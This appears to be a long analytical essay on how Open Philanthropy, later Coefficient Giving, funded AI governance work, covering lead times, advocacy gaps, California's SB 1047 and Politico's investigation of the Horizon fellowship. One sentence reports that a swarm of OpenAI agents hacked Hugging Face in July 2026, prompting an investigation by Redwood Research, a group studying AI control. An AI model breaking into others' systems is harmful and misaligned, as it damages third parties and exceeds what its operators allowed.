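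The field did less well by the higher standard of getting lasting rules adopted. The American executive order lasted fifteen months, Congress passed nothing significant, and others had started the process that produced the European rules. Berger also wrote that policymakers would have been slower to act without Open Philanthropy's early work. That is likely true of the White House, which relied on people from CSET and RAND, and possibly true of Britain, but the European Commission had proposed its law before the surge.

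A year later, in 2025, Berger was less confident. He wrote that he had not predicted how strongly opponents would organise against safety rules, and he wondered whether the field could realistically have been better prepared for a more hostile environment. Grantees had prepared to inform officials who were willing to listen, and had much less experience of facing organised opposition.

Politico ran a headline saying that the network "took over Washington". In the article, both supporters and critics attributed the network's reach to Washington's lack of staff who understood technology. A dozen fellows stood out because so few other people in their offices knew the subject. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, and he hoped fellowships like his would become unnecessary.

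### Gaps that money could have filled

The field had no bill ready at the end of 2022. In April 2023 Alstott's proposal was unfinished, and Muehlhauser thought none of his ideas was detailed enough to put into law. Clarke had warned that a subtle loophole can make a regulation useless, so drafting takes time and specialists. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Politico there was a sense that Congress would give technology "one shot" before losing interest. If so, a draft finished a year late would be of little use.

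Money would have closed this gap quite easily. Washington has many lawyers who draft legislation for a living, and Open Philanthropy had already hired a consulting firm for its report on military testing. Funders held back because they were unsure what the bills should say. But a funder can commission several competing drafts at little cost, without committing to or campaigning for any of them. The drafts would also have moved some of the debate from "regulation" in general to specific clauses.

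Better drafts might not have produced a federal law in 2024, because senators never got to the point where they needed only the wording. California is a better test of whether drafting mattered, because its legislature did pass a bill that year. The bill protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers to assess risks before releasing a model, but the governor vetoed it. Berger noted that the original version had mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents. Involving them in an earlier round of drafting might have removed some of their objections.

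**Advocacy.** Six of the nine advocacy groups on the 2025 list began that work after ChatGPT's release.

| When the group began advocacy | Groups | Estimated staff in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, Center for AI Safety | 33 |
| 2023 | Pause AI, ControlAI | 30 |
| 2024 or 2025 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI Futures Project, CeSIA, International AI Governance Alliance | 16 |

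More than half of the staff in the table belong to the newer groups. Some of these groups could have started earlier with a willing funder, since Open Philanthropy had funded this kind of organisation in housing and criminal justice. Recruiting members early would have been much harder. Few people join a campaign about a technology they have never used, and ChatGPT gave the public its first direct experience of what these systems could do. Early funding would probably have produced a small staff with contacts and political experience, ready to grow in 2023.

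It is less clear that more advocacy would have changed the result in Congress. Berger said an explicit, vocal and well-organised lobby against AI safety rules emerged in 2024, partly, he thought, because of the large sums at stake. He also suspected that advocates had sometimes overreached. He singled out opposition from supporters of open-source AI (models that anyone can download and alter) as damaging. A funder could have paid for talks with them before 2022, when there was no bill to fight over yet. Groups skilled at building coalitions would have been more useful here than louder ones.

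Open Philanthropy hired its first director of communications in August 2024, and early in 2025 it was about to add two senior communications officers and its first director of government relations. Berger had written that the public's interest in AI had surprised his organisation, but the technical progress had not. The wider field was no better prepared for public communication. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, was founded in 2023.

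A few press officers and some opinion polls would have cost very little, so lack of money cannot explain the gap. Karnofsky's wariness of publicity, which he expressed in 2016, is a better explanation. Some campaigners also believed that funders avoided paying for public calls for a pause to protect their influence elsewhere. That caution made some sense in 2017, when the field could stay quiet. By 2023 journalists were writing about AI every day, and the field had few spokespeople with experience answering critics who called the extinction warnings science fiction.

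Funders could have afforded a large fellowship programme to place technical staff in governments before 2022. Open Philanthropy spent $23.2 million on Wytham Abbey, which would have paid for about 120 fellows at $190,000 each. The programme could not have grown that much in one year, because it also needed good applicants, mentors and offices willing to take them. But the backgrounds of the first class of fellows suggest that there were far more suitable scientists and engineers than longtermists, and TechCongress had been finding such people since 2015. Earlier money would have made a clear difference here, and doubt about policy goals was not an obstacle.

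Earlier funding could not have helped model testing as much. The most worrying abilities appeared in systems that companies built from about 2020 onwards, and outside researchers often could not access those systems. In late 2023, Open Philanthropy called for proposals on better tests of AI agents and spent roughly $25 million on them. By early 2025 the American and British governments were using some of the results. A similar call in 2021 would have drawn fewer and weaker proposals, but even a handful of experienced testers would have been valuable to the two governments when they were founding institutes in the same month.

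**Standing on the political right.** The field had contacts among Republicans. Senators Rounds and Young had Horizon fellows on their staff, Senator Hawley backed licensing, and Alstott had sent his proposal to staff of both parties. But the field's people in the executive branch had joined under Biden, and their main achievement was Biden's executive order. None of the nine advocacy groups was a conservative organisation with its own followers. When Trump took office, nobody on his side made saving the order a priority.

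The need for such a group has since become clearer. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that much of Trump's own movement favoured AI regulation, but a few technology leaders, including his former AI adviser David Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, talked him out of signing an order that May. Soon afterwards he signed a weaker one. It is voluntary and asks companies to show the government their newest models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the earlier draft. The release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model able to find security flaws very quickly, had moved the administration further than any organisation on the right had. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under Biden, told an interviewer that the release triggered the order (KIOS's *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government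 review* (2026)).

Grants before 2022 could have helped, since Republicans held the White House until January 2021 and many conservatives already distrusted large technology companies. But Open Philanthropy was an awkward source, because Moskovitz and Tuna were major donors to the Democrats. A conservative group that depended on their money would have had trouble convincing other conservatives that it was independent. Other donors would have been more credible, but the field had few of them. The political setting therefore explains more of this gap than of the others. One part of Biden's policy survived the change of government. The American AI Safety Institute, founded in the weeks after the order, still exists as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, perhaps because a government that dislikes regulation can still want to know what the models can do.

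## Whether money spent late could make up for the delay

Open Philanthropy spent far more on AI after 2023 than before. Whether that could make up for its earlier caution depends on lead time, the years between funding a person or institution and their being able to influence policy. A funder can double its budget quickly, but a new think tank still needs time to hire people, publish work and win the trust of officials.

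### How long the early grants took to matter

| What Open Philanthropy paid for | First money | A later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | The American rule on chip exports, October 2022 | Nearly 4 years |
| AI work at CNAS | 2020 | A CNAS expert recommends licensing AI, 2023 | About 3 years |
| First class of technology policy fellows | January 2022 | Fellows attend a Senate AI forum, September 2023 | 20 months |
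| MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers | 2019 | More than 100 trainees a year, 2024 | About 5 years |
| The YIMBY housing movement | 2015 | Major state housing reforms, 2023 | About 8 years |

Lead times were shortest for grants that funded experienced people. CSET and the first fellowship class both drew on people with established careers. The table doesn't count the years they spent building those careers, because someone else had paid for that time. A student entering the field has to build that experience first.

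MATS started with much less. Its first grant, according to Coefficient Giving's annual letter of March 2026, was $250,000 for a side project by students at Stanford. The first class had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. It now admits 4% to 7% of applicants and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A funder could not have bought this record in a single year, because each class had to do well enough to attract the next.

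Of these cases, the housing movement is the closest to political advocacy, and it took the longest. In the early 2010s many academics already believed that zoning rules made homes more expensive, but almost nobody was organising to change them. Open Philanthropy was sure of its goal and funded small groups and a conference, but the large victories still took about eight years. New York City's biggest zoning reform in more than 60 years followed in 2024, and California passed another major law in 2025.

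These cases turned out well, and the funder likes to tell some of them. Other grants probably took longer or never mattered. Four years is therefore a reasonable guess for an institution that can recruit experienced people, but an optimistic one for a group that has to train its own staff or build public support.

### Why waiting looked cheap

Four years is a long delay only if the important decisions are close, and Open Philanthropy's staff thought they were probably some way off. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and wrote that he would have given the subject a lower priority without that estimate. But if a 10% chance is spread evenly over the 20 years, each year of delay adds only half a percentage point to the chance of being too late.

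Muehlhauser's range for the start of the decisive years, or "crunch time", was 2025 to 2060, which suggested little urgency either. A simple calculation, not his own, illustrates why. Suppose crunch time is equally likely to start at any point in those 35 years, and building useful capacity takes four years. A funder that starts in 2021 is ready in 2025 and cannot be late. One that starts in 2023 is ready in 2027, and is late only if crunch time starts in the first two years of the range, a chance of about 6%.

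The result changes a great deal if the date is nearer or the work takes longer.

| Crunch time begins between | Years needed to prepare | Chance of being late, starting in 2021 | Starting in 2023 | Starting in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2060 | 4 | 0% | 6% | 11% |
| 2025 and 2035 | 4 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 2025 and 2030 | 4 | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| 2025 and 2060 | 8 | 11% | 17% | 23% |
| 2025 and 2035 | 8 | 40% | 60% | 80% |

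A funder could weigh this risk against what it hoped to learn by waiting. In Muehlhauser's example, knowing beforehand whether the policy is harmful raises the benefit of spending $1 million from 20 units to 50. Suppose the funder waits two years for the research and work finished late has no benefit. If the chance of being late is 6%, waiting is the better choice when the research has at least a 4% chance of showing whether the policy is harmful. The research needs a 17% chance if crunch time will begin by 2035, and a 44% chance if it will begin by 2030.

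Almost any research programme has at least a 4% chance of success, but few on such a hard question have a 44% chance. The case for waiting to campaign for particular laws therefore depended heavily on the dates funders expected. Waiting to train people was hard to justify whatever dates they expected, because most of that training would have been useful whichever policies the research supported.

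The calculation also leaves out surges of public attention like the one in 2023, because Muehlhauser's range did not cover them. Officials are ready to act during these surges, which can happen more than once and can come years before the decisions that matter most. On the same four-year assumption, a funder had to start by 2019 to be ready for the 2023 surge. CSET did start in 2019, but most of the other governance grants came later.

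Missing a surge does less harm than missing crunch time. Interest in AI safety among policymakers fell in 2024, and Biden's executive order lasted only fifteen months, so some of what a better-prepared field might have won in 2023 would also have been lost. Other results have lasted, such as the European rules for general-purpose models and the American and British testing institutes. The people who help design such institutes affect what governments can do later.

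### The charge that long timelines drove the funding

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, blames wrong forecasts for much of the funders' record. In December 2025 he made this argument in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* and asked for evidence against it. He believed that, until ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy had based its funding on the mistaken beliefs that transformative AI was most likely 30 or more years away and that the chance of AI ruining humanity was below 10%.

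His main example was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when somebody could afford that much. Cotra derived the computation estimates from comparisons with biology. One, based on the learning a human brain does in a lifetime, was about 10^28 operations. Another, based on all the computation in animal brains over evolution, was about 10^41, ten trillion times as many. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years. Her median date was 2050.

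Because the range is so wide, the date depends mostly on how much weight each comparison gets. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *Counterproductive Altruism*, praised the method but thought the requirement was much lower, and according to one commenter he arrived at a 50% chance by 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people had chosen their dates by intuition and then looked for numbers to fit. Defenders of the method replied that it was a framework for making assumptions explicit, and that other ways of forecasting were worse.

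One commenter, who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, accepted Yudkowsky's description of Open Philanthropy's beliefs in 2020, a median timeline of about 30 years and a risk of about 10%. But the commenter thought these beliefs made little difference to grants for technical research, because researchers prefer to plan for the case where AI comes soon, when their work can do the most good. Open Philanthropy's staff also tried to stop grantees from copying their opinions, and once declined to tell the commenter's group what they believed.

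Another commenter went further and said that most AI safety money had been aimed at futures in which AI came sooner or was more dangerous than Yudkowsky's figures implied. The commenter cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement, which treated a one-in-ten chance within 20 years as a reason to act. A funder that planned only for the most likely date would have done very little about AI in 2016.

Yudkowsky didn't accept the one-in-ten figure as a defence. He compared it to a well-dressed expert's announcement, on a sinking ship, of a 10% chance that it will sink within a week, just as the passengers start moving toward the lifeboats. His opponents answered that hardly anybody was moving toward the lifeboats in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy was one of the few organisations telling people to.

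Yudkowsky's own forecasts also came up, including an even-money bet he made in 2017, partly in jest, that AI would kill everyone by 2030. One commenter, who gave a 55% chance that AI able to do so would exist by 2037, thought Yudkowsky was slightly ahead of Cotra. The events that would decide between them have not happened yet. Berger conceded part of Yudkowsky's case in Coefficient Giving's letter, writing that people who expected advanced AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had.

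Most of this argument concerns technical research, and the replies are less convincing for policy. A technical researcher can assume that AI will arrive soon and start work immediately. But it makes sense to postpone most spending on particular laws until research shows which ones help only if there is time to wait. CSET fits the claim that Open Philanthropy prepared for early arrival, but the tiny sums for work on particular policies fit Yudkowsky's account better. Still, Muehlhauser's range starts in 2025, so he was not assuming 30 safe years.

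One commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but would not say so in public. They worried that others would hear that AI was important and rush to build it without hearing that it was dangerous. If such reticence was common, the published forecasts conveyed less urgency than some insiders felt, and so gave policymakers and other donors less reason to prepare.

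### A delay made of reasonable decisions

A long delay can happen without a wrong forecast. Tuna regretted such a delay in acting on lead poisoning, which affects about half the children in poorer countries. In his 2024 review, Berger described how that delay built up.

- Open Philanthropy first considered lead in 2019, and a report it had commissioned came out in 2021. GiveWell was already making grants for lead, so staff reasoned that it had the problem covered.
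- In July 2022 the person who had led GiveWell's work on lead moved to Open Philanthropy and was due to bring the grants with him. Staff spent the next nine months investigating the problem and comparing it with others, and the results kept supporting the case for action.
- In March 2023 they were about to advertise for someone to run the work. They held off because a wider review of budgets was under way, and gave lead its own budget six months later.

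In the two and a half years after the report appeared, staff made only three grants related to lead. Berger wrote that each decision seemed reasonable in isolation, but together they made "a painfully long delay". He concluded that staff should have started on the best opportunities while they kept investigating, even at the risk of having to cut back later.

AI governance funders similarly had a series of good reasons to wait a little longer. They lacked ready grants in 2016, their goals were unclear, there was a pause after FTX collapsed, and they were short of staff in 2023. As a result, Open Philanthropy first openly invited proposals on AI governance eight years after it had made AI a major priority.

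Lead differs from AI governance in two important ways. More investigation of lead was never likely to reveal a reason to stop, whereas more investigation of AI policy might. Open Philanthropy was also spending substantial sums on AI governance throughout, but not on lead. Still, the lesson Berger drew applies to fellowships and bill drafting.

Late money made up for some of the lost time in reducing lead exposure. In 2024 Open Philanthropy started a joint fund with other donors and raised $104 million to spend over four years, more than doubling philanthropic spending on the problem in poorer countries. The fund could grow quickly partly because a charity devoted to eliminating lead exposure already existed and became one of its first grantees.

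### How spending grew after 2023

The plan to double spending on catastrophic risks began with hiring, and the first open invitation for governance proposals came only in 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* covered technical tools for governance, government policy, AI company policies, international agreements, law, and strategic analysis.

The invitation made applying easy. Open Philanthropy suggested spending no more than an hour on the first form and aimed to answer within three weeks. But it still brought in new groups slowly. A first grant was usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with a larger one possible if the work went well, and Open Philanthropy discouraged people from founding new organisations with broad aims. A group that received its first money at the end of 2024 might therefore not have grown much until 2026. Open Philanthropy still listed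 improving the field's "strategic clarity" as one purpose of the research grants.

Later spending grew much faster, according to Coefficient Giving's account of 2026 and Berger's letter.

| Year | Technical AI safety research | All technical safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million | $65 million |
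| 2026 | Not stated | On course to pass $1 billion | More than $150 million so far |

The figures in the middle column probably include those in the first. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. Berger had warned in a March letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

None of the columns is for governance, where the clearest sign of growth is a $68 million grant to Epoch over three years, which Muehlhauser helped recommend. That is about $23 million a year for one research group, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy's total grants for AI governance in 2022.

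In his 2025 review, Berger admitted that spending on technical safety research, which had received roughly $50 million in 2024, had been "too slow". He was not referring to the caution over policy. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people, disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants, and the staff's failure to notice quickly enough that better AI systems were making the research more productive. He made a similar admission about protecting AI models from theft, which no one on the staff had clearly been responsible for. He called the year's progress on policy disappointing, but he did not say that more or earlier money would have improved it.

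### What late money can buy

Late money works best when a capable organisation already exists. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, received $36 million in November 2025. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started years earlier. Without that help, Redwood would not have existed to receive the $36 million. In July 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate.

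Funders can also shorten their own part of the delay. Coefficient Giving now usually needs one person's approval besides the investigating grantmaker's. It approved $10 million for a mathematician's new AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation. Similar rules could have been in place in 2020, when one person investigated many of the governance grants.

A funder that moves faster does little to shorten the rest of the lead time. Coefficient Giving itself argues that "organizations need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans", so money today is worth more than money in two years. It gives this as a reason to spend heavily in 2026, but the same reasoning applies just as well to 2021.

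Staff also cost more now. According to the annual letter, some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at AI companies, and Coefficient Giving expects to help other organisations raise their pay. Smith quotes Berger as saying that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. He thinks philanthropy should build up expertise before governments are ready to regulate, partly so that regulators can hire the people who have it. That was a good argument for training more people before 2023, while there was less competition for them.

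Even with larger budgets, funders would have found less to fund in the early years than they did later. The blogger thezvi, who has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that it was hard to find worthy applicants in 2021, but that there were plenty in 2024 and more in 2025. The early grants may be part of the reason, since they trained some of the people who later applied. If so, late spending did more good because of those grants, so it is hard to treat it as a replacement for early spending.

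Much more money may be coming. By one estimate, stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI will create about $370 billion in new philanthropic wealth, which at 10% a year would mean nearly $40 billion in annual giving to all causes. Coefficient Giving is expanding now partly so that organisations will be ready to use it. Chen (2026) reports in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public, and asks how much of the field's funding would vanish if AI companies lost most of their value. One person Chen consulted thought this might matter less than it seems, because such a crash would probably also slow AI down and make the work less urgent.

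### Whether funders still neglect advocacy

The larger budgets have not ended the complaint that funders prefer research to politics. One critic estimated in 2025 that three researchers were working on American AI governance for every advocate. The critic argued that this was backwards, because a few researchers can supply ideas to many advocates, but research cannot replace people who press legislators to act. The critic said good proposals had become "orphaned", with nobody to turn them into bills or campaign for them.

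The critic's main example was the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that lobbied for AI safety laws and closed in 2025 after the main funders turned it down. The critic found that almost none of the funders' staff had made grants at an ordinary foundation, and urged the funders to hire experienced political advocates. Grantmakers could also set written criteria for lobbying groups, such as the number and quality of their meetings with congressional offices, and score applicants against them. One funder objected that groups would then fill their calendars with pointless meetings. That is a real risk, but governments score homeless shelters and inspect restaurants in this way, and those systems still function.

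Open Philanthropy's reply to the Center for AI Policy gave reasons that had little to do with sign uncertainty. Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas and its work with officials, but doubted its political skill, thought its lobbying record too weak, and wasn't convinced the grant would achieve much that wouldn't happen anyway. It also had an especially high bar for groups that mainly lobby, because their donors get less favourable tax treatment and there wasn't enough money for all the good ones. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, likewise said it had found more promising policy groups than its donors could fund.

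Two of these reasons are hard to check from outside because neither funder published scores or named the groups it preferred. The tax argument is stronger. Groups that lobby freely can't offer American donors a tax deduction. Moskovitz and Tuna can fund such work anyway, and Open Philanthropy has done so in other fields, but it can't easily ask other donors to do the same.

The complaint also draws the line between research and advocacy too sharply. The 2024 invitation covered government policies detailed enough for officials to debate and adopt, and help with legal drafting. Together, these were much of what the orphaned ideas lacked. The invitation listed research, training, general support for existing organisations and other projects as eligible for funding. It did not list campaigning or include a campaign group among its examples, although a group that campaigned could in principle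 have applied for general support.

Coefficient Giving has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney argues that many disagreements over AI policy are really about which future will arrive, and that the best response is to build institutions that can adapt and correct their mistakes. Open Philanthropy was already doing something close to this in 2020, when it paid for capacity. This is a good plan for advising governments, but it doesn't provide the voters, donors and allied groups needed to pass a bill that an industry opposes. Those took about eight years to assemble in housing, so a campaign that started in 2025 and took as long would be ready around 2033.

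## What the caution may have prevented

A campaign for AI laws that started in 2017 and took eight years, as the housing campaign did, would have been ready in 2025. It would have spent much of that time promoting whatever seemed wise in 2017, a year before OpenAI built the first of the GPT models that led to ChatGPT. Funders feared that such work might lead governments to regulate too early or regulate the wrong things, or lead officials to see AI mainly as a race between states. They also feared that one political party might adopt safety as its cause and the other might then reject it, and that they might spend heavily on goals they later gave up.

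Nobody can observe the harm that unmade grants would have done, but a reviewer can take policies that people were discussing at the time and ask how heavy spending on them would look now. A fair assessment depends on what the funder's staff could have known, because a grant's results are an unreliable guide to whether it was sensible. It also depends on whether anyone could have undone the damage. A mistake that a company or legislature can correct within a year is worth risking for a much smaller benefit than a permanent mistake would be.

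### Three ideas from before ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote fairly fluent text, and withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to produce spam and false news. It released that version in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Some people in the field wanted researchers to adopt such restraint as a norm. A funder that had spent heavily on promoting that norm would have mixed results today. GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage, so the episode gave critics an easy example of a false alarm. Companies later became secretive without philanthropists' encouragement, and OpenAI cited competition as well as safety when it withheld details of GPT-4 in 2023. Safety researchers have also gained from open-weight models, which anyone can download and study. Still, OpenAI reversed its decision in nine months, so a mistake about a voluntary norm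 would have done fairly little harm.

A general AI law would have been a worse mistake. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, with strict duties for uses such as screening job applicants. This scheme was a poor fit for a model that could do almost anything. An American law drafted in 2019 would probably have had the same flaw, and Congress revises its technology laws so rarely that the flaw might have lasted. Europe could add rules for general-purpose models because negotiators were still working on the bill when ChatGPT appeared. In hindsight, paying for people who could amend an unfinished bill would therefore look better than paying to finish a statute before 2022.

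In a note to *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser listed a third group of ideas, 17 examples of safeguards for projects that develop high-stakes AI. They included preventing model theft, background checks on staff, and policies for whistleblowers and for reporting problems. They followed the principle of "defense in depth" used in nuclear reactors and aviation, where several independent protections guard against the same disaster. Some of these safeguards have since become policy goals, though he was not proposing them as laws. Berger wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had recognised early that protecting models from theft was important.

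| Idea | What people knew at the time | How heavy spending would look now | Could a mistake be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint in publishing AI research | Nobody had much evidence about misuse | Mixed | Yes, though lost credibility is harder to recover |
| A general AI law | Most AI products did one job | Bad if the law was finished before 2022 | Rarely, in Congress |
| Protecting models and whistleblowers | Other dangerous industries already used such safeguards | Good | Fairly easily |

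In 2021, staff had good reason to doubt that anyone could write a lasting general law for such a fast-changing technology, but they could have seen that this doubt hardly applied to securing a model or protecting an employee who reports a danger.

### Premature regulation, and the fight over California's SB 1047

Karnofsky had feared in 2016 that publicity about AI risk would bring premature regulation and make researchers hostile. The publicity came in 2023, and there was far more of it than the field could have bought. Congress passed no significant AI law in 2023 or 2024, so publicity was much less likely to produce hasty American regulation than he had feared. His fear of hostility was more accurate, though the hostility came mostly from companies, investors and developers of open-source AI.

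In California, for example, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety, the Open Philanthropy grantee behind the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill through its political arm. In its later versions the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess the risks before release, follow a written safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers.

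Open-source developers objected that they could not shut down copies that other people had downloaded, and feared that the law would hold them responsible for what those people did. Wiener narrowed the bill to meet these and other complaints, but by then the opposition had organised. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, decided that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without regard to how people used them.

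Newsom had a point. Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model and reported that its final training run had cost under $6 million. A threshold set in dollars would soon have been out of date, which is the kind of error cautious funders had feared.

But California went from a flawed bill to a narrower law in a year. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, by the same senator. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. This quick correction weakens Flynn's 2017 fear that early policy choices are hard to reverse. A failed bill is also much easier to recover from than a bad law, because nobody has to repeal it.

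The fight still set open-source developers against safety advocates. Berger thought the advocates might have avoided this, since they had themselves benefited from open-weight models. He did not estimate how much of the backlash came from any "avoidable oversteps", and the opponents' arguments about cost and competition would have applied to almost any binding rule.

### AI as a race between states

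This is the one of the four harms that most clearly happened. Both parties in Washington now discuss AI largely as a contest with China, and caution about policy grants did little to prevent it. Open Philanthropy's largest governance grantee, CSET, supplied much of the analysis behind the case for chip export controls. The Washington Examiner has noted that national security hawks and effective altruists tend to agree on those controls. The alliance gave the field more influence than it had on most other subjects, but many hawks want the controls in order to stay ahead of China, whether or not anyone uses the lead to make AI safer.

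Withholding money could not have stopped this change. China published a national AI strategy in 2017 and Congress created its commission on AI and security the next year, so the contest had powerful backers before CSET opened. Funders could still have paid for more work to counter it. In 2020, Open Philanthropy listed several papers it thought had helped, including studies of practical ways for rival countries and companies to cooperate on AI and advice on competing without causing accidents. More grants for such work would have carried little risk of worsening the rivalry.

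Opponents of safety rules have also come to use the idea of a race, arguing that rules at home will help China win. Muehlhauser had raised a similar doubt about tighter regulation, but he meant it as a question for research, and it was still unanswered when companies began using the argument against particular bills.

### Grants that funders came to regret

In his reviews of 2023 and 2024, Berger discussed five regrets about Open Philanthropy's own work at some length. Four were about delays in acting on lead exposure, hiring for catastrophic risks, funding technical safety research, and protecting AI models from theft. The fifth was about a grant Open Philanthropy had made for Wytham Abbey.

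Open Philanthropy had agreed in advance with Effective Ventures, the charity that received the grant, that it would ask for a sale if the venue did not prove good enough value. By March 2024 it had asked, and the charity was to spend the proceeds on its running costs and other projects, so the financial mistake was partly reversible. Berger blamed himself for a harm that a sale could not repair. As co-chief executive, he had not objected to the purchase because he saw no great risk to Open Philanthropy. He had not foreseen that a building people could mock as an "effective altruist castle" would become a symbol of hypocrisy and harm many people who had nothing to do with it.

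Berger remarked that a funder has been too timid if none of its grants look worse after its expected money halves. The remark was about value for money, but it can extend to harm. The $1 million grant with a 15% chance of harm only just met the illustrative bar of $40,000 a unit. A funder that made ten unrelated grants of this kind would have about an 80% chance of doing harm at least once, even though each grant was worth making. A funder that made very few policy grants would be expected to have an unblemished record in policy.

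However, a law that a funder comes to regret is worse than a building it regrets, because other people have to live under the law. The list of regrets is also a little misleading, since Open Philanthropy could not regret campaigns it had never funded. Muehlhauser changed his mind about subsidies for chip factories between 2022 and 2023, and a campaign for them might have been on a longer list. Berger also chose which mistakes to discuss, and a delay is usually less embarrassing to admit than harm.

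### The Politico investigation

Funders considered training people a safer use of money than campaigning. But in October 2023 the fellowships became the main target of the most damaging article yet written about the field, Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* in Politico. Bordelon reported on the Horizon fellows and made three main charges against Open Philanthropy's network.

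One charge was hidden influence. American law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. But Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, said such fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Remco Zwetsloot replied that Horizon pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 had said that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's page no longer had this wording.

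Critics also alleged financial conflicts of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Karnofsky had married its president. Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana. Moskovitz answered that he would put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups, while critics expected licences to protect the companies that already had them.

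The fight over SB 1047 partly tested that disagreement. Most of the largest developers opposed the bill, though they should have welcomed it if safety rules mainly protected them. But SB 1047 did not require a licence to train a model, so they might have felt differently about a licensing law that kept rivals out.

The last charge was that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and invasions of privacy. A RAND spokesman said analysts could study both. Analysts can, but senators have little time, and a subject that fills their briefings displaces others.

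The story changed as it spread. Within days Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". A week after the investigation, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded groups linked to effective altruism had recently opened there. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) accused the network of seeking policies that favoured Silicon Valley. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, summarised the same reporting as a story about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation.

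Effective altruists disagreed about how much of this was fair. In the discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, one commenter thought it reasonable to ask about the investments, board seats and marriage, but guessed that other industries' dealings with Congress would look no better. Others complained that Politico had held the critics to a lower standard. For instance, it had quoted one critic asking what the basis was for claims about AI risk, when the movement had published many essays on that question. Another commenter replied that those essays were written for readers who already accepted the premises, and that the movement had to make its case to everyone else.

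Berger wrote a few months later that it was good for people to ask hard questions and that he wanted more funders in the field. As evidence that his grantees did not all agree, he cited research on biological weapons. One group had found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, while RAND had reported that current models did not increase the risk.

The episode weakens the idea that paying for capacity is safe because it commits nobody to a policy. Horizon said it pursued no particular policy goals, but that did not answer Stretton's objection to the funder's own policy interests, or Skaggs's suspicion of an attempt to mask the funder's ties to the programme. Opponents can attack a registered lobbyist for requesting a particular law, but not for hiding the request. Open Philanthropy could easily have reduced the suspicion of concealment by having hosts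 publish who paid each fellow's salary.

### Safety as a partisan cause

These attacks came from both left and right, for different reasons. Opinion on SB 1047 also cut across party lines. A Democratic legislature passed the bill, but a Democratic governor vetoed it. Nancy Pelosi opposed it, while Elon Musk, who was then campaigning for Donald Trump, supported it. In 2023 and 2024, people's opinions about safety rules depended at least as much on their view of the technology industry as on their party.

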